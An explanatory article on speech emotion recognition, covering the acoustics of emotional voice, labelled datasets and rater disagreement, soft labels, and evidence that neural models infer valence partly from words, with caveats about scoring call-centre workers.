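# Recognising emotion from voice tone, and using the result in decisions about people

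## What voice emotion systems claim to measure

A voice emotion system is software that takes recorded speech and outputs an emotion label, such as "angry", or a score, such as how positive the speaker sounds. Researchers call this task speech emotion recognition. Psychiatrists were already using electroacoustic analysis to look for emotional disturbance in the voice early in the twentieth century, according to Scherer's *Vocal communication of emotion* (2003). Speech engineers began working on the problem much later, and companies now sell these systems, mainly to call centres.

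Behavioral Signals' *Functionality and definitions*, part of the manual for one commercial system, explains that the software cuts incoming speech into two-second segments and returns several labels for each, with a confidence figure for every option. In the manual's example, one segment receives a "positivity" result of neutral (0.82), negative (0.16) and positive (0.02). The software also labels that segment "weak" in strength (0.57) and "neutral" in emotion (0.55), with "sad" at 0.43. It estimates speaking rate, hesitation and engagement, along with the speaker's gender and age bracket. It can also score a whole utterance, which ends at a pause or a change of speaker, and the company expects better accuracy from these longer stretches.

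The 0.82 is the model's confidence in "neutral" over the two alternatives, not a measure of how much emotion the speaker shows. Behavioral Signals' *Get results after completion* has a second example, in which a speaker says one mild sentence about life and consciousness, lasting under five seconds, and the final emotion label is "angry". The confidence in that label is 0.38, against 0.37 for "neutral" and 0.23 for "happy". "Neutral" was the leading label in two of the three shorter segments, and the positivity result for the whole sentence was also neutral. A supervisor who saw only the final label would probably conclude that the speaker was angry.

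Some systems also act on the result during the call. An older Behavioral Signals manual, *Interim results specification*, lists alerts for when an agent sounds too weak or appears agitated, and another for when the customer has sounded negative and the agent could show empathy.

### How emotion can reach the voice

Speech begins when air from the lungs sets the vocal folds in the larynx vibrating. The rate of vibration, in hertz, is the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. The sound then passes through the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nose), which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. The strengthened bands, or formants, shift as the tongue moves and the vocal tract changes shape. In *Good vibrations*, a review of 108 studies of positive emotion in the voice, Kamiloğlu, Fischer and Sauter (2020) stress that a speaker can control the vocal folds and the vocal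 tract independently, so two utterances at the same pitch can still sound quite different. Most of what software measures falls under five headings.

| Feature | What the software measures | What a listener notices |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Rate of vocal-fold vibration | A high or low voice |
| Loudness | Energy in the sound wave | A loud or quiet voice |
| Speech rate | Syllables or words per unit of time | Fast or slow talking |
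| Voice quality | Irregularity between one vibration and the next, in timing (jitter) or strength (shimmer), and the share of noise in the sound | Hoarseness, breathiness, creakiness |
| Spectral features | Spread of energy over low and high frequencies | A sharp or soft tone |

Emotion can alter all of these through the body. Anger, fear and happiness activate the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for effort. Heart rate and blood pressure rise, the mouth dries and the muscles may tremble. According to *Emotional tones of voice affect the acoustics and perception of Mandarin tones* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2023), speech then tends to become loud and fast, with strong high-frequency energy. Sadness has the opposite effect, making speech slower and reducing its high-frequency energy. Breathing is one link between the body and the voice. *Emotional and Interactional Prosody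 across Animal Communication Systems* describes how an aroused speaker may build up more air pressure beneath the larynx, which affects both loudness and pitch.

People also shape their voices on purpose, or out of habit. Scherer calls the bodily influences push effects, and *The Production and Perception of Emotionally Expressive Walking Sounds* contrasts them with pull effects, the expressive cues people learn from their culture. A call-centre greeting is mostly pull, because the agent has learned what a welcoming voice sounds like and produces it many times a day. A raised pitch in the recording could come from either source, or from something unrelated to emotion, such as a bad line that makes the agent speak up.

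Researchers have searched for decades, with partial success, for acoustic signatures that would let software identify each emotion. Intense anger tends to be high and bright, while boredom tends to be low, quiet and slow. But Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell (2024), in *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, reviewed the work published between 1996 and 2021 and could not extract a definitive description of how specific emotions sound because the studies disagreed, an outcome they call disappointing. Part of the reason is that one word can cover several states. "Anger", for example, includes both explosive rage and cold, controlled anger, which sound quite different.

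### Categories and dimensions

One way systems describe emotion is by picking from a list of categories, such as angry, happy, sad and neutral. Categories are easy to understand, but somebody has to choose the list, and the software will give a bored or embarrassed speaker one of the listed labels even if none fits.

The alternative is to place each utterance on a few continuous scales. Valence is how positive or negative the emotion is. Arousal, which some researchers call activation, is how energised or calm it is. Many researchers add dominance, which runs from weak or submissive to strong or in control. Anger, for example, is negative and high in arousal, while contentment is positive and low in arousal. The "positivity" output in the call-centre example is a coarse version of valence. The "strength" output, which Behavioral Signals elsewhere describes as running from calm to excited,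 is close to arousal.

Arousal is easier to read from sound than valence, as anger and joy show. The two emotions have opposite valence, but both are high in arousal, which drives much of what is easiest to measure in a voice. Chang and colleagues' summary of earlier studies reports that mean pitch rises in both angry and happy voices. Kamiloğlu and colleagues find that happy voices are generally loud, with high and variable pitch, a description that would also fit many angry voices. Human listeners have some of the same difficulty. In studies of acted expressions from Western countries that Scherer compiled, people recognised joy 95 per cent of the time from the face but 57 per cent from the voice. They recognised anger about equally well from both, at 78 per cent from the face and 77 per cent from the voice.

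In a 2012 experiment, software predicted arousal from the voice much better than it predicted valence. Busso and Rahman, in *Unveiling the Acoustic Properties that Describe the Valence Dimension*, used 947 utterances by 47 speakers from a German television talk show. Raters had scored each utterance for valence, arousal and dominance, and Busso and Rahman averaged the scores across raters and trained a model to predict them from acoustic features alone. The correlation between prediction and rating, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none, was 0.80 for arousal, 0.76 for dominance and 0.32 for valence. This means the model accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in arousal ratings and about 11 per cent of the variation in valence ratings.

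The voice may still carry some information about valence. Scherer rejects the old view that it conveys only arousal, because listeners distinguish emotions from the voice almost as well as from the face overall. He suggests that researchers had concentrated on pitch, energy and speech rate, the features most tied to arousal, while valence may show more in how the vocal folds vibrate and how the speaker articulates. Busso and Rahman tested a similar idea by comparing utterances that raters had judged similar in arousal but opposite in valence. Of 4,368 acoustic features, 435 separated the two groups at the 5 per cent significance level, about double the 218 expected by chance if none carried any information. Over 80 per cent of the 435 were spectral, which roughly fits Scherer's suggestion.

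Dashboards can mislead readers by showing arousal and valence side by side, to the same number of decimal places, even though the sound of a voice is much better evidence of arousal than of valence.

### What the speaker feels and what others hear

Suppose an agent near the end of a long shift answers a call brightly. The felt emotion is the agent's tiredness and wish to go home. The expressed emotion is the good cheer conveyed by a raised pitch and brisk pace. The perceived emotion is whatever the customer hears, which may be friendliness or, if they notice a slight strain, forced cheer. A "positive" score for this call would match the expressed emotion, and probably the perceived one, but would not match how the agent feels.

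Scherer describes how voices communicate emotion using the lens model, which he borrowed from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. The speaker's state affects measurable properties of the voice. The listener hears the voice, perhaps through noise or over a distance, and infers a state from what they hear. Communication can fail at any of these steps. The emotion may not change the voice reliably, the changes may be distorted on the way to the listener, or the listener may use the wrong rule to interpret a good signal.

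Software takes the listener's place in this sequence, and it usually learns from labels that record how clips sounded to human raters. In the talk-show data, raters chose the picture that best matched the emotion they perceived, and nobody asked the guests what they had felt. A model trained this way predicts perceived emotion, and any claim about felt emotion needs further evidence that the voice reveals what people feel. Behavioral Signals itself cautions, in an explanatory page, that observable cues are "evidence to interpret, not hidden mental facts", but a label such as "angry" does not include that caveat.

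### Tone and words

A recording of speech holds information about emotion in both what the person said and how they said it. Researchers call the melody, loudness and timing of speech its prosody. Prosody can contradict the words, as when someone who has just missed a train says "That's wonderful" in a negative tone.

*Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier work as finding that words are better suited to recognising valence, and tone to recognising arousal and dominance. That fits the difficulty of telling anger from joy by tone. Two people shouting may sound much alike, but the words "we won" and "get out" show which of them is joyful and which is angry.

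Products combine tone and words in different proportions, and their names don't reliably show the mix. Jabra advertises *Engage AI*, a call-centre product, as measuring tone of voice and not words. The cloud provider AWS says its "voice tone analysis" combines linguistic and tonal information. The people being analysed may have no way to find out which kind of system is in use. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports interviews with union representatives at eight British call centres. The representatives said that developers and managers typically assure staff that the software analyses only the content of a call, but many suspected that it analysed tone too.

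A system that receives no transcript can still respond to words, because the audio contains them. Wagner and colleagues built models that received only audio, and traced the models' success on valence to linguistic information they had learned implicitly. A score sold as a reading of tone may therefore depend partly on vocabulary. A complaints agent who has to say "sorry", "delay" and "cancelled" all day could then score lower than a sales colleague who speaks in the same tone.

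### Reliability and validity

A good score would be both reliable and valid. In measurement theory, a measurement is reliable if it gives the same answer when someone repeats it, and valid if it measures what its makers or users say it measures.

Software normally returns the same numbers when it is given the same file twice, but this kind of reliability is easy to achieve. It is harder to get similar scores from two recordings of one person in the same mood on different telephones, or similar labels from two raters who hear the same clip. Validity depends on reliability to some extent, because a score that varies at random cannot track anything, but a consistent score can still be wrong.

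In an early study of personality, Scherer recorded German and American men in simulated jury discussions, collected personality ratings from the men and their peers, and asked other people to judge the men's personalities from voice alone. The listeners judged extroversion correctly, using vocal cues that were related to it. Most also firmly believed that a resonant, warm, low-pitched voice indicated emotional stability, but pitch was unrelated to emotional stability among these speakers. A model trained on the listeners' judgments would reproduce this mistake, and it would look accurate if tested against more of their judgments.

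Validity also applies to a particular claim about the software, not to the software as a whole. A positivity score might be a fair measure of how cheerful an agent sounds to customers but a poor measure of whether the agent is content. The claim that the score is related to how well the agent does the job needs its own evidence.

Anyone deciding whether to trust or permit such a system should first ask what the score is meant to represent and whether it is based on tone, words or both. They should then ask who labelled the training speech, how accurate the model is on new voices and recordings, and whether that accuracy holds across groups, languages and cultures. If the score is meant to show what speakers feel, they should next ask for evidence from the speakers themselves. Questions about how errors would affect the people being scored, and whether the use is fair and lawful, make sense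 only after these.

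## Collecting speech and labelling its emotion

A model learns to recognise emotion by training on recordings that people have labelled. Its developers choose the recordings and the people who label them, and both choices limit what the model's scores can mean.

### Acted and natural speech

The simplest way to record angry speech is to ask an actor to perform it. In 1998, ten professional German actors recorded EMO-DB, the Berlin Database of Emotional Speech, in an echo-free chamber. Each spoke the same ten everyday sentences in six emotions and a neutral tone, imagining a suitable situation each time. With some extra versions, this produced 817 recordings. Burkhardt, Schrüfer and colleagues (2025), in *EmoDB 2.0*, report that over 3,000 studies have used the collection, most of them in machine learning, although its makers had planned to examine the acoustics by hand.

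In two English collections, RAVDESS and CREMA-D, actors speak fixed sentences with different emotions. The words stay the same while the tone changes, so a model cannot identify the emotion from vocabulary. RAVDESS has 24 professional actors performing eight emotions, most of them at two levels of intensity. The actors speak only two set phrases, in what *An integrated approach for mental health assessment using emotion analysis and scales* describes as a neutral North American accent. CREMA-D has more varied speakers. According to *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, its 91 actors are aged 20 to 74 and come from several ethnic backgrounds.

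IEMOCAP is a compromise between acting and ordinary talk. Five pairs of actors, each pair a man and a woman, performed scripted and improvised dialogues, so every speaker had someone to respond to. MSP-Podcast is closer to ordinary talk because it uses recordings that people had already published online.

| Collection | Type of speech | Language | Speakers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMO-DB | Acted, ten set sentences | German | 10 | 817 clips |
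| RAVDESS | Acted, two set sentences | English | 24 | 1,440 clips |
| CREMA-D | Acted, 12 set sentences | English | 91 | 7,442 clips |
| IEMOCAP | Acted dialogues, scripted and improvised | English | 10 | 10,039 clips, 12 hours |
| MSP-Podcast 2.0 | Natural, from podcasts | English | 3,641 identified | 267,905 clips, 409 hours |

Acted speech is often criticised because actors don't feel the emotion and so exaggerate it. Burkhardt and colleagues accept this but still defend acted collections, because clear, clean recordings are good for comparing methods and some applications deal with emotion as a deliberate signal. In EMO-DB, listeners tended to give higher naturalness ratings to the recordings whose emotion they identified more consistently (a correlation of about 0.82), so clarity need not come from overacting. But those listeners were comparing actors with other actors, so the result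 can't show how close any of them came to real anger.

The problem with natural speech is that most of it sounds neutral. Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025), in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, describe a ten-year effort to get round this. They searched for podcasts on emotional topics with licences that allow redistribution, and collected 6,007. Software cut the audio into turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds, since a shorter clip gives a rater too little to judge and the emotion may change during a longer one. Other programs discarded clips with music, heavy noise or more than one speaker. The researchers then used existing emotion models to search the millions of remaining turns for those likely to be emotional.

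That last step is somewhat circular, because old models are used to choose the speech that trains new ones. Busso and colleagues tried to limit the effect by using over 48 selection criteria from different kinds of model. They also built a separate test set from 117 podcasts without this step. Raters labelled 46 per cent of that set neutral, against about 30 per cent of the whole corpus. Even after the search, the corpus has only 1,943 clips labelled fear and 79,117 labelled neutral.

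Speech described as "natural" also varies widely. Podcast hosts speak for an audience into a decent microphone, so their speech differs from that of a customer disputing a bill over a poor line. There are collections of call-centre speech, such as CEMO, which has 20 hours of French from 688 speakers, but they are much smaller than the podcast collections.

### How raters label a clip

An acted clip is labelled with the emotion the actor was asked to perform, but listeners have to label the emotion in a podcast clip. At least five raters heard each MSP-Podcast clip. They scored valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 7, using small cartoon figures as a guide, and chose one main emotion from eight categories or typed in their own. They could also tick any other emotions they heard.

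Datasets differ widely in how many people rate each clip. IEMOCAP had six raters, with at least three for each clip, and its scales run from 1 to 5. CREMA-D had 2,443 raters. *Deep Learning Techniques for Speech Emotion Recognition, from Databases to Models* reports that they supplied 223,260 ratings, or about 30 per clip.

Paid online workers first labelled the clips in MSP-Podcast. In 2021 its makers noticed that workers were taking new tasks the moment they appeared, which suggested bots, and that some batches came back with every clip marked "happy". They eventually removed 430 workers whose ratings agreed poorly with those of others, and moved the labelling to students at the University of Texas at Dallas. 75 students produced 66 per cent of the corpus's 1.4 million annotations, an average of nearly 12,700 each.

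The students received weekly reports on how closely they agreed with one another. Those who fell below a threshold had to re-label clips they had labelled differently from their colleagues, and then saw the colleagues' answers. This probably reduced careless labelling, but it also taught students to hear emotion as the rest of the group did, so the improved agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right.

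### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is very common. Suppose two raters each call 80 per cent of clips neutral and 20 per cent angry, without listening to any of them. They will agree on 68 per cent of clips by luck (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that raters show with the disagreement that chance would produce:

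alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance. If the two raters disagree on 16 per cent of clips, and chance would produce disagreement on 32 per cent, alpha is 0.5. For scores on a scale, the usual version squares the difference between two raters' scores, so a disagreement between 2 and 6 counts 16 times as much as one between 5 and 6. Kappa, a related statistic, is often used for categories.

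| Agreement in MSP-Podcast | Whole corpus | Podcasts chosen without emotion models |
|---|---|---|
| Valence (alpha) | 0.508 | 0.228 |
| Arousal (alpha) | 0.441 | 0.205 |
| Dominance (alpha) | 0.386 | 0.212 |
| Main emotion category (kappa) | 0.411 | 0.294 |

Busso and colleagues consider the kappa of 0.411 high for natural speech labelled with eight categories. Raters disagreed about valence roughly half as much as they would have by chance. They agreed more on valence than on arousal, even though arousal is easier to judge from sound, probably because they could hear the words.

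The right-hand column matters more for most buyers, because a system that scores every call will mostly process unselected speech. Raters labelled everyday talk far less consistently than the corpus as a whole. Busso and colleagues attribute the lower figures to neutral speech being harder to label. Alpha also tends to fall when clips are alike, because less disagreement is then expected by chance.

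### From several ratings to one label

Most models need a single label for each clip, and when raters give scores, the label is usually the mean. Suppose five raters score a clip's valence at 2, 3, 4, 6 and 6. The mean is 4.2, close to the neutral midpoint of 4, but only one rater heard the clip as neutral. Two heard it as negative and two as clearly positive. A second clip rated 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 would also get 4.2, and a model trained on means would treat the two clips as equally neutral.

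The first label is also sensitive to who rates the clip. Removing the rater who gave 2 would raise it to 4.75, and removing one of the raters who gave 6 would lower it to 3.75, on the other side of neutral. Its standard error, the typical amount by which the mean would vary between panels of five such raters, is 0.8 of a point. Alpha does reflect the difference between the two clips. The average squared gap between pairs of raters is 6.4 for the first and 0.4 for the second.

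When listeners choose between categories, the label is normally the category with the most votes, even if that is only two out of five. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) examines this rule in Emozionalmente, an Italian collection of 6,902 acted clips by 431 speakers. Five listeners judged every clip, choosing from seven categories. In 66 per cent of these judgements, the listener chose the emotion the speaker had been told to perform. The winning category matched that emotion for 79 per cent of clips. But all five listeners agreed on only 26 per cent of clips, and in another 10 per cent the vote was a tie, which the researchers broke by taking whichever tied emotion came first in their list. Poor recordings explain little of the disagreement, as leaving out ratings that listeners had flagged for low audio quality raised alpha, a measure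 of agreement, only from 0.476 to 0.501.

Other collections have no tie-break. MSP-Podcast labels clips "no agreement" when raters don't agree on an emotion category, which happens for 48,180 of its 267,905 clips (18 per cent). Researchers often drop these clips. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) excludes them from an earlier release of the corpus, even though it studies valence, arousal and dominance scores, which exist whether or not raters agree on a category. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* attracted 93 research teams, and its test set contained no such clips.

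Leaving out clips whose intended emotion listeners often miss makes a test easier. For two decades the public version of EMO-DB left out 281 recordings, about a third of the total, because fewer than 80 per cent of its 20 judges had recognised the intended emotion. This removed almost half of the sad recordings and hardly any of the angry ones. When Burkhardt and colleagues put the missing clips back into the test, the share of clips a model identified correctly, averaged across emotions, fell from 0.89 to 0.83. The model had been trained only on the clear clips. Adding ambiguous clips to its training improved its results on both versions of the test.

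Software in use still has to deal with callers whose emotion is unclear. Burkhardt and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to flag such speech as unsuitable for prediction. A model that doesn't will give these callers a label whose accuracy nobody has tested.

### Who the raters are

A different panel might give different labels, and several studies have looked for patterns in how different listeners rate emotion. In *Detecting gender differences in perception of emotion in crowdsourced data*, Memon, Dhamyal and colleagues (2019) had 3,343 people in 80 countries rate 17,600 clips of natural speech. They compared one woman's and one man's rating of each clip. On average, the women gave higher scores for valence, arousal and dominance. With so many clips, even a small difference would be statistically significant, so the finding is better evidence that a difference exists than that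 it is large.

The speaker's gender made no significant difference in that study. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) found a difference in RAVDESS, where raters judged women's recordings more intense than men's after adjustment for the emotion, phrase and intended strength. The raters may have been biased, or the 12 actresses may have given stronger performances than the 12 actors, which ratings alone can't rule out.

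In *Achieving Fair Speech Emotion Recognition via Perceptual Fairness*, Chien and Lee studied 7,362 clips from IEMOCAP, whose raters were two men and four women. They compared each clip's final label, chosen by vote, with the consensus among the men and the consensus among the women. Overall, the men's consensus matched the final label in 81 per cent of clips and the women's in 60 per cent. For clips labelled neutral, the figures were 90 per cent for the men and 35 per cent for the women. For clips labelled frustrated, they were 29 and 76 per cent. This pattern would be consistent with the women often hearing frustration in voices that the men thought neutral.

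Six raters are far too few to show how men and women in general hear emotion, and the gap may reflect the habits of the two men. Either way, the men and the women disagreed on 59 per cent of these clips, so using one or two different raters could have changed a great many labels in one of the field's standard collections.

Chien and Lee's remedy is to train one model to predict emotion while removing information about whether a label came from male or female raters, then a second that lets the user switch between predictions of how the men and the women would label a clip. For neutral speech, a measure of how far the first model favours one gender's perception fell from 0.650 to 0.350, where 0 is ideal, but accuracy also fell. Somebody still has to decide which gender's perception to use when scoring an employee.

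Labels also depend on the raters' culture and the speaker's accent. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech software, cites studies in which raters judged speakers from their own cultural background more accurately, and did worse with accents they didn't share. Bias against foreign-accented speakers can also affect how clear their speech seems. If raters unfamiliar with a dialect mistake its ordinary melody for irritation, they will label it "angry", and a model trained on those labels will learn to repeat the mistake with every speaker of that dialect. Adding raters from the same background would not help, since they would tend to make the same mistake.

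### Keeping the whole vote

Some researchers think the field has been wrong to treat disagreement between labellers as a defect. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, argues that differences in perception are useful information and that majority voting discards it. If two people hear anger and two hear sadness, the accurate description may be that the clip sounds like both.

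The simplest way to keep that information is to train the model on the proportions of votes. *VoxEmo* (2026) gives the example of five raters, where one votes neutral, two vote angry and two vote sad. The training target, which researchers call a soft label, is then 0.2 neutral, 0.4 angry, 0.4 sad and 0 happy. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) applies the same idea to MSP-Podcast.

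Scoring has to change as well. One model might give this clip 0.90 for angry and 0.05 each for sad and neutral, while another gives 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Both models are right if the tie-break picks "angry" and wrong if it picks "sad". The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted and actual proportions, so lower is better. It is 0.395 for the first model and 0.005 for the second, whose prediction was much closer to what listeners heard.

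Giordano and colleagues found that training on vote proportions hardly changed how often their models predicted the emotion with the most votes, but it improved the average Brier score from 0.236 to 0.162. An evaluation of only the top label would have missed this improvement.

Soft labels also make it possible to train on clips whose listeners reached no consensus, which were about 19 per cent of the training clips in the Interspeech challenge. Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, kept those clips by using the distribution of votes as the label. They finished among the top three teams, although several other design choices contributed to that result. Because five votes only roughly indicate how listeners in general would label a clip, they also left out some votes at random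 during training so that the model would not rely on the exact split.

Another approach is to model each rater separately. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) starts from 1,998 MSP-Podcast raters, partly because a large pool makes it more likely that a new rater will resemble someone the model has already learned from. Methods like this need individual ratings, which aren't always available. For example, EMO-DB's individual ratings have been lost, and only averages remain.

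The case for keeping disagreement is strong, but some votes aren't worth keeping. A bot that marks everything "happy" adds no information, and the dissertation accepts that some disagreement comes from inattention. But filters for bad raters usually remove people who disagree with the rest, which may also remove a careful listener who hears a dialect correctly when the others do not. A vote distribution also can only preserve differences among the people on the panel.

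### What the label can mean

A valence label of 4.2 in MSP-Podcast is the average rating given by a handful of listeners, very often students at one Texas university, after hearing a few seconds of speech. In an acted collection, the label may instead be the emotion the actor was told to portray, which also isn't a record of what the speaker felt. Judges sometimes filter out the less convincing performances.

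Even a company that only wants to know how its agents sound to customers needs raters who resemble those customers and heard similar calls. A supplier should be able to tell a buyer how many people rated each clip, who they were, how much they agreed and what happened to the clips they disagreed on.

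## Training a model to score valence from sound

Training adjusts a model until the scores it gives to labelled clips come close to the raters' scores. The software receives each clip as a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings. Speech software commonly uses 16,000 readings a second, so a five-second clip contains 80,000, which the model has to reduce to one valence score. Engineers used to choose which properties of the sound to measure, but newer models learn what to measure from large amounts of speech. They score valence far more accurately, largely because they have learned to recognise words.

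### Features chosen by hand

The software cuts the waveform into overlapping frames of a few hundredths of a second, short enough that the voice changes little within each one, and takes the same measurements from every frame. It estimates pitch by finding the delay at which the waveform best matches a shifted copy of itself. A waveform that repeats every 5 milliseconds, for example, has a pitch of 200 Hz. It computes energy by squaring the readings in the frame, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

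The software measures jitter by comparing the lengths of neighbouring vibrations. If three successive vibrations last 5.0, 5.1 and 4.9 milliseconds, the differences between neighbours are 0.1 and 0.2 milliseconds. These average 0.15 milliseconds, which is 3 per cent of the average vibration length, so the jitter is 3 per cent. Shimmer is the same calculation applied to the height of each vibration.

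Other measurements describe the sound's spectrum. Formants appear as peaks in its smoothed outline. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) describe the outline as a whole. To get them, the software adds up the energy in a series of bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones to roughly match human hearing. It takes the logarithm of each total, then expresses the resulting curve as a sum of standard wave shapes, from a broad slope to fine ripples. Each coefficient is the amount of one shape, and the software usually keeps only the first dozen or so.

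A three-second clip with a new frame every 10 milliseconds produces about 300 values for each measurement, and a longer clip produces more. The software therefore summarises each measurement over the whole clip, using statistics such as the mean, standard deviation and percentiles, so that every clip has the same number of features. Research teams used to pick their own measurements and did not always calculate them the same way. *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS) for Voice Research* (Eyben, Scherer and colleagues, 2016) proposed a small standard set to fix this. *A cry for help* (2023), a study of newborn babies' cries, explains that the extended version, eGeMAPS, turns 25 frame-level measurements into 88 features. *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction* (2026) says that these include pitch, loudness, formants, jitter and shimmer, and that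 researchers still widely use the set as a baseline.

The last step is to fit a model that turns the features into a score. Support vector regression was a common choice, and in its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

valence = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈₈x₈₈

Here the x values are the clip's 88 features, the w values are their weights, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights to bring most predictions within a set margin of the raters' average. It ignores errors inside the margin and penalises larger errors outside it more heavily. It also favours small weights, which makes the model less likely to depend on a quirk of a few training clips.

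Busso and Rahman used this method in their 2012 talk-show experiment, with 4,368 features for only 947 utterances. With so many features, a model can easily find patterns that exist only in its training data. They therefore kept features that were related to the labels but not to one another, which raised the correlation for valence from 0.22 to 0.32. They don't say whether they chose these features using the training speakers alone. If they also used the test speakers, the reported improvement would be larger than the real one.

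They also trained models on one type of feature at a time. The correlation with rated valence was 0.28 for MFCCs, about 0.27 each for pitch and other spectral features, 0.16 for energy and 0.08 for voice quality. When they compared positive and negative utterances with similar arousal, the most useful single feature was how long the pitch stayed in the lowest quarter of its range. It stayed there longer in positive utterances, which also had a lower median pitch and a higher minimum energy at around 900 to 1,300 Hz. These findings were useful leads at the time, but they came from one television programme and from a search through thousands of features on a small number of clips.

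### Features learned from unlabelled speech

Unlabelled speech is far more plentiful than labelled emotional speech, so networks such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM learn in two stages. The first stage, pre-training, uses thousands of hours of recordings without emotion labels. In the versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT that Wagner and colleagues tested, the first few layers turn the waveform into a list of 512 numbers for every 20 milliseconds. Pre-training hides some of these lists, and the later layers, called transformer layers, use information from across the clip to predict what belongs in the gaps.

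The networks differ in how they fill a gap. wav2vec 2.0 picks the hidden piece out of several candidates. For HuBERT, the developers first sort short pieces of speech into groups with similar MFCCs, and the network predicts which group each hidden piece belongs to. In later rounds, they sort the pieces again using the network's own outputs. WavLM's training is similar and includes noisy speech.

Pre-training encourages the network to learn about words, though nothing in this stage concerns emotion. A network that has learned common sequences of speech sounds can fill gaps better, just as a person who hears "thank you for your pa—" before a cough can fill in the rest because they know the word "patience".

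The second stage, fine-tuning, uses the emotion labels. The model turns a five-second clip into about 250 lists of numbers, one for every 20 milliseconds. Average pooling combines these into a single list by averaging the numbers at each position, and a small output section turns that list into scores for arousal, dominance and valence. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the output section and the transformer layers to bring the scores closer to the raters' labels. Wagner and colleagues' best model overall was a version of wav2vec 2.0 pre-trained on 63,000 hours of speech, including audiobooks and telephone calls. They fine-tuned it on 62 hours of labelled clips from MSP-Podcast.

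An option that needs less computation is to freeze the transformer layers, leaving them as they were after pre-training, and train only the output section. Comparing frozen and fine-tuned models has proved a good way to find out what a model learns from fine-tuning.

### The valence gap

Researchers usually judge these scores by the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which measures agreement between predictions and labels, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. On MSP-Podcast, a strong 2021 model that worked from sound reached 0.745 for arousal but only 0.377 for valence. Wagner and colleagues' model also reached 0.745 for arousal, but 0.635 for valence, and a version with half the transformer layers reached 0.638 for valence. The gap between arousal and valence was much smaller than in the 2021 model, although Wagner and colleagues' model received no transcript.

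Wagner and colleagues then ran several experiments to find out why. In the first, they transcribed each clip with speech recognition software, converted the transcript into numbers with BERT, a model trained on written English, and trained a new output section on the sound and text together. Adding the text should have helped any model that was not already picking up the words from the sound. It improved valence predictions for models pre-trained on several languages, but not for two of the best models, including the wav2vec 2.0 one. It made arousal and dominance predictions slightly worse.

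The researchers also removed the emotional tone by having a speech synthesiser read the transcripts available for about half of the test clips in a neutral voice. They then compared the models' valence scores for the synthetic speech with raters' labels for the original recordings. The models that had done well on the originals also did well on the synthetic versions, in which only the words could convey emotion. When the researchers repeated the test with frozen models, which had not been fine-tuned, agreement fell to almost zero. Fine-tuning, rather than pre-training alone, had taught the models to connect words with valence.

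With a quarter of the labelled clips, arousal and dominance came within 0.02 of their best results on MSP-Podcast, but valence kept improving until the model had about three-quarters of the clips. This fits the explanation that the model judges valence partly from words, since more clips bring more vocabulary and more chances to learn which words go with positive and negative ratings. A network with the same design but no pre-training mostly did worse than an older type of network, and did especially badly on valence.

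A follow-up paper, *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* (Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues, 2022), repeated the synthetic-speech test on the whole test set with open-source software. The valence and dominance columns in its table appear to be swapped for the real recordings, judging by the earlier paper. The figures below correct for this.

| Agreement with raters (CCC) | Arousal, real voice | Valence, real voice | Arousal, flat synthetic voice | Valence, flat synthetic voice |
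|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.745 | 0.635 | 0.041 | 0.386 |
| Frozen model | 0.696 | 0.400 | 0.014 | 0.015 |

The fine-tuned model predicted valence from a flat reading of the words about as well as the 2021 model had from real voices (0.377), even though the speech recognition software had a word error rate of about 35 per cent. Arousal scores became useless without the tone, so they depend on how people speak.

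The frozen model scored 0.400 for valence on real voices but almost nothing on synthetic ones, so it was probably responding to tone rather than words. *Wav2Small* (Kounadis-Bastian, Schrüfer and colleagues, 2024) reports similar figures for small networks trained to imitate a large model's scores. The large model reached 0.676 for valence and the small ones about 0.37 to 0.42. The researchers attribute the difference to the small networks' lack of word cues, though they didn't test this with synthetic speech. About 0.4 therefore seems a reasonable estimate of how well tone alone predicts valence on these podcasts, at least with the methods tried so far.

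In *Comparing Data-Driven and Handcrafted Features for Dimensional Emotion Recognition*, Vlasenko, Vyas and Magimai.-Doss used support vector regression to predict emotion scores from different sets of features. On the English dialogues in IEMOCAP, 6,373 hand-built features gave a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.379 for valence. Features from a wav2vec 2.0 model already fine-tuned on MSP-Podcast raised it to 0.683, but the CCC for arousal rose only from 0.667 to 0.702. On the German talk-show recordings that Busso and Rahman had used, the same change raised the CCC for valence from 0.235 to 0.324 and did not improve it for arousal. When the researchers skipped the regression and used the English model's own scores for the German speech, the CCC for valence was −0.121, slightly below the 0 that indicates no agreement.

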